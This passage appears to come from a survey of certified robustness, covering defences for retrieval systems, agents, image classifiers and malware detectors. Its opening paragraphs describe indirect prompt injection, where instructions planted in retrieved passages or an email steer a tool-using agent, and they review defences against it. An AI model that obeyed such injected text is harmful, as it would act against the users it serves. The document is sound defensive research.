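A planted passage may contain instructions for the model instead of false facts, an attack called indirect prompt injection. RobustRAG's proof allows any content in the planted passages, so it also covers injected instructions, as long as they occupy at most $k'$ of the passages and the system only produces an answer.

Agents, which are language models that act through tools (for example, by reading and sending email), are harder to protect. If an agent's task is to deal with one particular email, voting across passages can't counter an instruction hidden in it, because there are no other passages.

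Some certificates cover related problems. *SMSR* (2026) applies Levine and Feizi's ablation argument to an agent's memory, where an attacker may have planted a limited number of entries. *PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the retrieved material, but it mainly targets false content rather than injected instructions. Its bound also doesn't guarantee that the answer stays correct, since one small word can reverse what a sentence says.

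Most defences against injected instructions in agents are supported by measurements rather than certificates. *PlanGuard* (2026) has a separate planner work out the expected actions from the user's request alone, then checks the agent's actions against that plan. No attack succeeded against it on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, but this result shows only empirical robustness. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such defences, concludes that they reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general.

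Deciding what to certify may be easier for agents than for free text. A tool call, such as a payment to a named account, has a fixed form, so a developer can list forbidden actions exactly. The certificate would then have to show that no injected text can make the agent take a listed action, whatever else the agent writes.

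## What the guarantees are worth in a deployed security system

A defender choosing a certificate for a working system has to weigh the attacks it covers against its running time and false alarms. The table gives one example from each family, using results from earlier sections. The bracketed figure under clean accuracy is for the same kind of model without the defence.

| Method | Attack covered | Largest certifiable insertion | Kind of guarantee | Model runs per decision | Clean accuracy | Control of false alarms |
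|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ (ImageNet) | Small changes to all pixels | None | Probabilistic | 100 to classify, 100,000 to certify | 57% (76%) | No alarm |
| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion (malware) | Any edits, anywhere in the file | 137 bytes for the median file | Probabilistic | 1,000 to classify, 4,000 to certify | 96.5% (98.9%) | Adjustable thresholds |
| Column smoothing, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | One patch | None | Deterministic | 224 | 51.5% (76%) | No alarm |
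| PatchCleanser (ImageNet) | One patch up to a preset size | None | Deterministic | 36 to 666 | 83.9% (84.8%) | No alarm |
| Chunk voting, 512-byte chunks (malware) | One patch, or added content that leaves old chunks intact | Almost the length of the file | Deterministic | One per chunk | 96.1% (97.0%) | Majority vote, not tuned |
| Non-negative MalConv (malware) | Appended content | Unlimited | Deterministic | 1 | 89.4% (94.1%) | Any threshold |
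| Erase-and-check with Llama 2 (prompts) | Text added at the end | The chosen limit, here 20 tokens | Deterministic | 21 | 92% of harmful and 97% of safe prompts | More checks cause more false alarms |
| RobustRAG, ten passages (news questions) | Planted passages | Four passages of any length | Deterministic | 10 | 81% | No alarm |

The tests used different data, so small differences between rows mean little. Among the malware detectors, only the monotone one has a certificate that covers a payload of any length, but it also loses the most accuracy. Its advantage is that the proof holds for any alarm threshold, so a company can lower the false alarm rate without losing the certificate. A company that scans a million harmless files a day would need to do this, because a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

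### Sampling errors add up

The error probability $\alpha$ applies to each certificate separately. At $\alpha = 0.001$, a million certified decisions may include about a thousand false certificates. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.05 in their RS-Del tests, which would permit 50,000 false certificates per million.

These figures are upper limits, and a false certificate does harm only if an attacker finds a successful change inside the claimed radius. Lowering $\alpha$ also shortens the largest certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote, going from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the largest Gaussian radius from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.53\sigma$, and keeping the same radius would take three times as many copies. At one in a billion, a million decisions would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one false certificate. For RS-Del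 at 99.5% deletion with 4,000 copies, cutting $\alpha$ from 5% to one in a million shortens the largest radius from 137 bytes to 136.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reuses one set of noise samples for every image to save time. Each certificate still has error probability $\alpha$, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set can produce many false certificates. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the input with knowledge of the noise, so a deployed system that reuses noise would have to keep it secret.

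### The defender sees only the received input

Most tests start from a clean image or file with a known label. A deployed system receives inputs whose correct label is unknown and which an attacker may already have altered. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate on such an input measures only the distance to the nearest input that the system classifies differently. If an attack has succeeded, that nearest input may be the clean original.

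*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows that altered images can have large certificates of their own. The alterations exceed the original images' certified radii, so the proofs are correct, but anyone who takes a large certificate as a sign of a clean image will be misled.

If the attacker stayed within the threat model, a certificate for a patched input also covers the clean original, so the attack did not change the prediction. If the attacker used a wider patch or two patches, the certificate guarantees nothing about the original. Either way, the model may have misclassified the original.

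Masking defences such as PatchCleanser can't certify an image whose patch has fooled the classifier, because the mask that covers the patch changes the prediction back.

MRCert, the 2026 method of Zhou and colleagues, gets around this by treating clean and patched images differently:

1. If the classifier gives the same answer on the whole image and under every pair of masks, MRCert returns that answer. It adds a certificate if the answer also stays the same under every set of three masks.
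2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask under which the answer stays the same whichever two masks it adds, and returns that answer. It adds a certificate if the answer under such a mask also survives any three further masks.
3. If no single mask passes, it tries the same test with pairs of masks and gives no certificate.

Step 2 handles an image with one patch, which the first mask hides. The certificate must cover every image that differs from this one by a second patch. One of the three further masks can hide that second patch, and the other two ensure that no other answer can pass the tests in steps 1 to 3.

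The table gives results on ImageNet, in percent. PatchCURE is a masking defence like PatchCleanser, and VOT is a form of column smoothing. For the last column, Zhou and colleagues ran a patch attack on 500 images:

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified on clean images | Certified on the clean image and all its patched versions | Certified on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
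| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 | 44.2 |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible | 12.8 |
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 | not tested |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 | 24.8 |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible | 0 |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | not tested |

PatchCURE's 12.8% includes only images on which the attack failed to fool the classifier. MRCert certifies attacked images without the loss of clean accuracy that column smoothing causes, but it certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE. A system that acts automatically only on certified answers would have to send more than half of the attacked images to a person or a fallback. Many clean images also lack a certificate, so a missing one does not indicate an attack. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

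At low alarm thresholds, RS-Del's certificate for a harmless verdict on a file with added content covers changes of only a few bytes. If a monotone detector judges such a file harmless, it will always judge the original harmless too.

### Rounding can break a proof

The Gaussian proof assumes exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result when it adds noise to a pixel value, so some noisy values can never come from certain originals. A base classifier can use this to check whether a noisy value could have come from a particular original.

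Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier for which the standard procedure gives a false certificate. The procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a brightness of 210/255, but the smoothed classifier gave a different answer at zero brightness, only 0.82 away. The problem grows with the number of pixels. Even if each pixel reveals which image it came from in only 1% of noisy copies, a noisy copy of one CIFAR-10 image can almost never be mistaken for a copy of a nearly identical image. The two noise distributions then hardly overlap, although the proof depends on their overlap.

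Voráček and Hein built a two-class classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. But every one of those images had another within a distance of 1 that the classifier labeled differently. They warn that a dishonest company could pass an official test this way if it knew the test images in advance.

Correcting the fault hardly changed the certificates for the trained networks they tested. Their repair rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid of values and draws those values directly using whole-number arithmetic, so the certifier can bound every remaining error. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, but only when the noise was reused. With fresh noise for each image, the time rose to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.65 to 129 seconds on ImageNet.

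For other kinds of certificate, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit at every step so that the true value always lies between them. The paper demonstrates this on linear models and exact certification methods.

A guarantee based on counting votes over chunks or strips only requires the network to give the same answer to the same data each time. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, which could flip a vote very close to the threshold, so a certifier should switch them off.

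### Certificates can help attackers

An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the region inside it, where no successful change exists. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps by attacking smoothed image classifiers at $\sigma = 0.5$ and comparing their method with standard attacks that ignore certificates. Where attacks succeeded, theirs found the smallest change for 73% of handwritten digits, 87% of CIFAR-10 images and 84% of ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, its median change had length 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best attack. The ImageNet advantage is harder to judge, because their attack succeeded on only 63% of images and the best-known standard attack on 82%.

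None of these attacks broke a certificate. On CIFAR-10, the successful changes were typically 56% larger than the certified radius. Such attacks also help defenders, because they give an upper bound on how much a better proof could enlarge the radius.

Cullen and colleagues recommend that a system release only the predicted class. Hiding the certified radius alone is not enough, because an attacker can recompute it from the class probabilities and the noise level. They did not test this defense, and an attacker could still train a substitute model. Their experiments cover small changes to images, not inserted blocks of content. A malware scanner loses little by withholding the rest of its output, since its users need only the verdict.

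### A certificate on features is not a certificate on files

Many malware detectors classify a list of features instead of raw bytes. Smoothing the features is easy, but attackers edit the file itself. A guarantee about the features therefore covers file edits only if someone also bounds how much an edit can change the features.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, smooth a detector that uses the 2,381 EMBER features. They make 50 copies of each file's features. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the feature groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. They use the Wilson interval, an approximate confidence interval, to compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the winning class's share of the votes across copies. They report the Gaussian radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$.

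This certificate does not follow from the proof, which requires noise on every feature. Here each feature reaches the classifier unchanged in 72% of copies. Suppose the base classifier outputs "malicious" whenever one particular feature is below a positive threshold. A file just below the threshold gets about 96% malicious votes, because only half of the copies with noise on that feature cross it. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and 48 of 50 votes, the formula certifies a radius of about 0.23. But raising the feature slightly, to just above the threshold, makes about 76% of the votes benign and flips the answer. The paper's classifier is a large set of decision trees, which split on this kind of threshold.

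The sample size and the Wilson interval matter much less than the choice of noise level. For 50 unanimous votes, the interval gives a lower bound of about 0.84, which is more cautious than the exact 0.87. Giri and colleagues search, file by file, for the largest $\sigma$ that keeps the lower bound above one half, but the Gaussian proof holds only if $\sigma$ is the same throughout the certified region. The search also usually stops where the bound is barely above one half, so the radius is close to zero.

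Even a valid radius would not cover edits to the file. The EMBER features include the file's size in bytes, and Giri and colleagues do not mention any rescaling. Without it, appending one byte changes the size feature by 1, more than three times the largest radius the method can produce at $\sigma = 0.3$.

Giri and colleagues nevertheless describe the verdict as guaranteed against any change made by PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. They report that the rewritten files' features had a cosine similarity of over 99% with those of the originals. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, not the distance between them, so two vectors of magnitude 1,000 can have a similarity of 99% and still be 141 apart.

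The rewriting barely tested the detectors, since the undefended one caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one 99.86%. They differed clearly only when Giri and colleagues also disturbed the features with random noise. The undefended detector caught 94.8% and the smoothed one 99.9% with 10% of the feature groups disturbed, and 84.1% and 99.6% with 40% disturbed. The smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and an attacker would not choose changes at random.

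*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) makes a narrower, valid claim. The system uses a language model to classify records of network connections. It adds noise only to the features an attacker can set directly, such as packet counts and port numbers, so the Gaussian proof holds for changes to those features. On one dataset, where 14 of the 25 features qualify, this certified 76% of connections for one model at a radius of 0.05. With noise on all features, the same model certified 4%, but a version trained for that noise certified 57%.

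Li's assumed attacker can change each of the 14 features by 0.05, so a certificate needs an L2 radius of $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.19$ to cover every such change. The two models tested had certified accuracies of 69% and 55% at that radius. However, a real attacker who sends more packets also changes the connection's overall data rate, which Li treats as only indirectly controllable and leaves outside the certificate.

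### How the certified malware detectors rank in practice

A malware scanner also has to be fast and keep working on new programs. Ponte and colleagues rank 30 Windows malware detectors in EXE-Bench by the average of four scores between 0 and 1. These are the F1 score on the test set, the F1 score on later programs, detection under attack, and speed without a graphics card. They trained on programs from 2017 or earlier and used programs from 2019 to 2022 to measure ageing. These are the winner and the versions of BBDnn, the best network:

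| Detector | Overall | F1 on test set | F1 on later programs | Under attack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn, undefended | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, chunks of fixed size | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| BBDnn, fixed number of chunks | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
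| BBDnn, random blanking | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

Chunk-voting versions of BBDnn had the third and fourth highest scores. Seven of the eight detectors that use random deletion or blanking were among the eight lowest. They scored low mainly because they are slow, since each decision takes 100 runs. BBDnn with deletion took about three seconds per file, and without the speed score it would rise from 22nd place to fourth. The 100 runs give only a verdict. Certifying a file takes about 4,000 runs, which would take about two minutes at the same rate.

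Ponte and colleagues set the ordinary detectors' thresholds to give false alarms on 1% of harmless files. They left the certifiable detectors on a plain majority vote because they thought a different threshold might interfere with the certificate. The certifiable detectors' false-alarm rates are therefore uncontrolled, and the F1 score only partly reflects them.

The certificates hold for any base classifier, so a defender can change the score at which the classifier calls one chunk or copy malicious and still use a majority vote. Huang and colleagues adjusted RS-Del's base classifier this way to keep the false alarm rate at 0.5%.

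The winner uses expert-chosen features, such as header fields, imported functions, section properties, and statistics on bytes and text strings. Ponte and colleagues credit this domain knowledge for the detector's accuracy, slower decline over time and resistance to attack. Added content does not remove a program's suspicious imports or original sections, which probably helps the detector resist attack. However, it was the only feature-based detector among the 30, so the benchmark provides little evidence about others of its kind, and the winner's score under attack is not a guarantee.

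Certificates also become less useful as a detector ages, because they don't help with new malware that the detector fails to recognize. The winner's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on later programs, and undefended MalConv's fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

### Does certification amount to security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their position paper that certified robustness does not yet make deployed systems secure, and that today's certificates may provide "security theater". They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with 75% of the vote, which has a certificate everywhere but is useless. They also worry that a company that believes its model is guaranteed will neglect other protections. The guarantee may not match the attack either, since a certificate for small pixel changes need not cover a rotated image.

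The position paper also criticizes how researchers test certificates. Most papers use the same few image datasets and rarely give buyers a useful comparison of how much computation each method needs. The position paper calls for realistic tests, limits on who can see the certificates, and shared, audited software modeled on OpenDP, a differential-privacy project whose contributors check both code and proofs.

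Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection could be worse than none, because the word "guarantee" encourages complacency, which could do more harm than the certificate does good. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how users of certified systems behave.

The best case for certificates is their use before deployment. The defender knows the right answers on a labelled test set, so the objection about altered inputs does not apply. The defender can compare two detectors by certified accuracy, and no better attack can push either one below its certified figure.

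Certificates against block changes fit real attacks, such as stickers and appended bytes, better than the small-radius L2 certificates that much of the criticism targets. Chunk voting can force an attacker to almost double a file's size, and with a monotone detector, adding content doesn't help an attacker evade detection.

A defender can run a certified detector alongside an ordinary one, as Microsoft has done with its monotone models, but the combined system then raises the false alarms of both.
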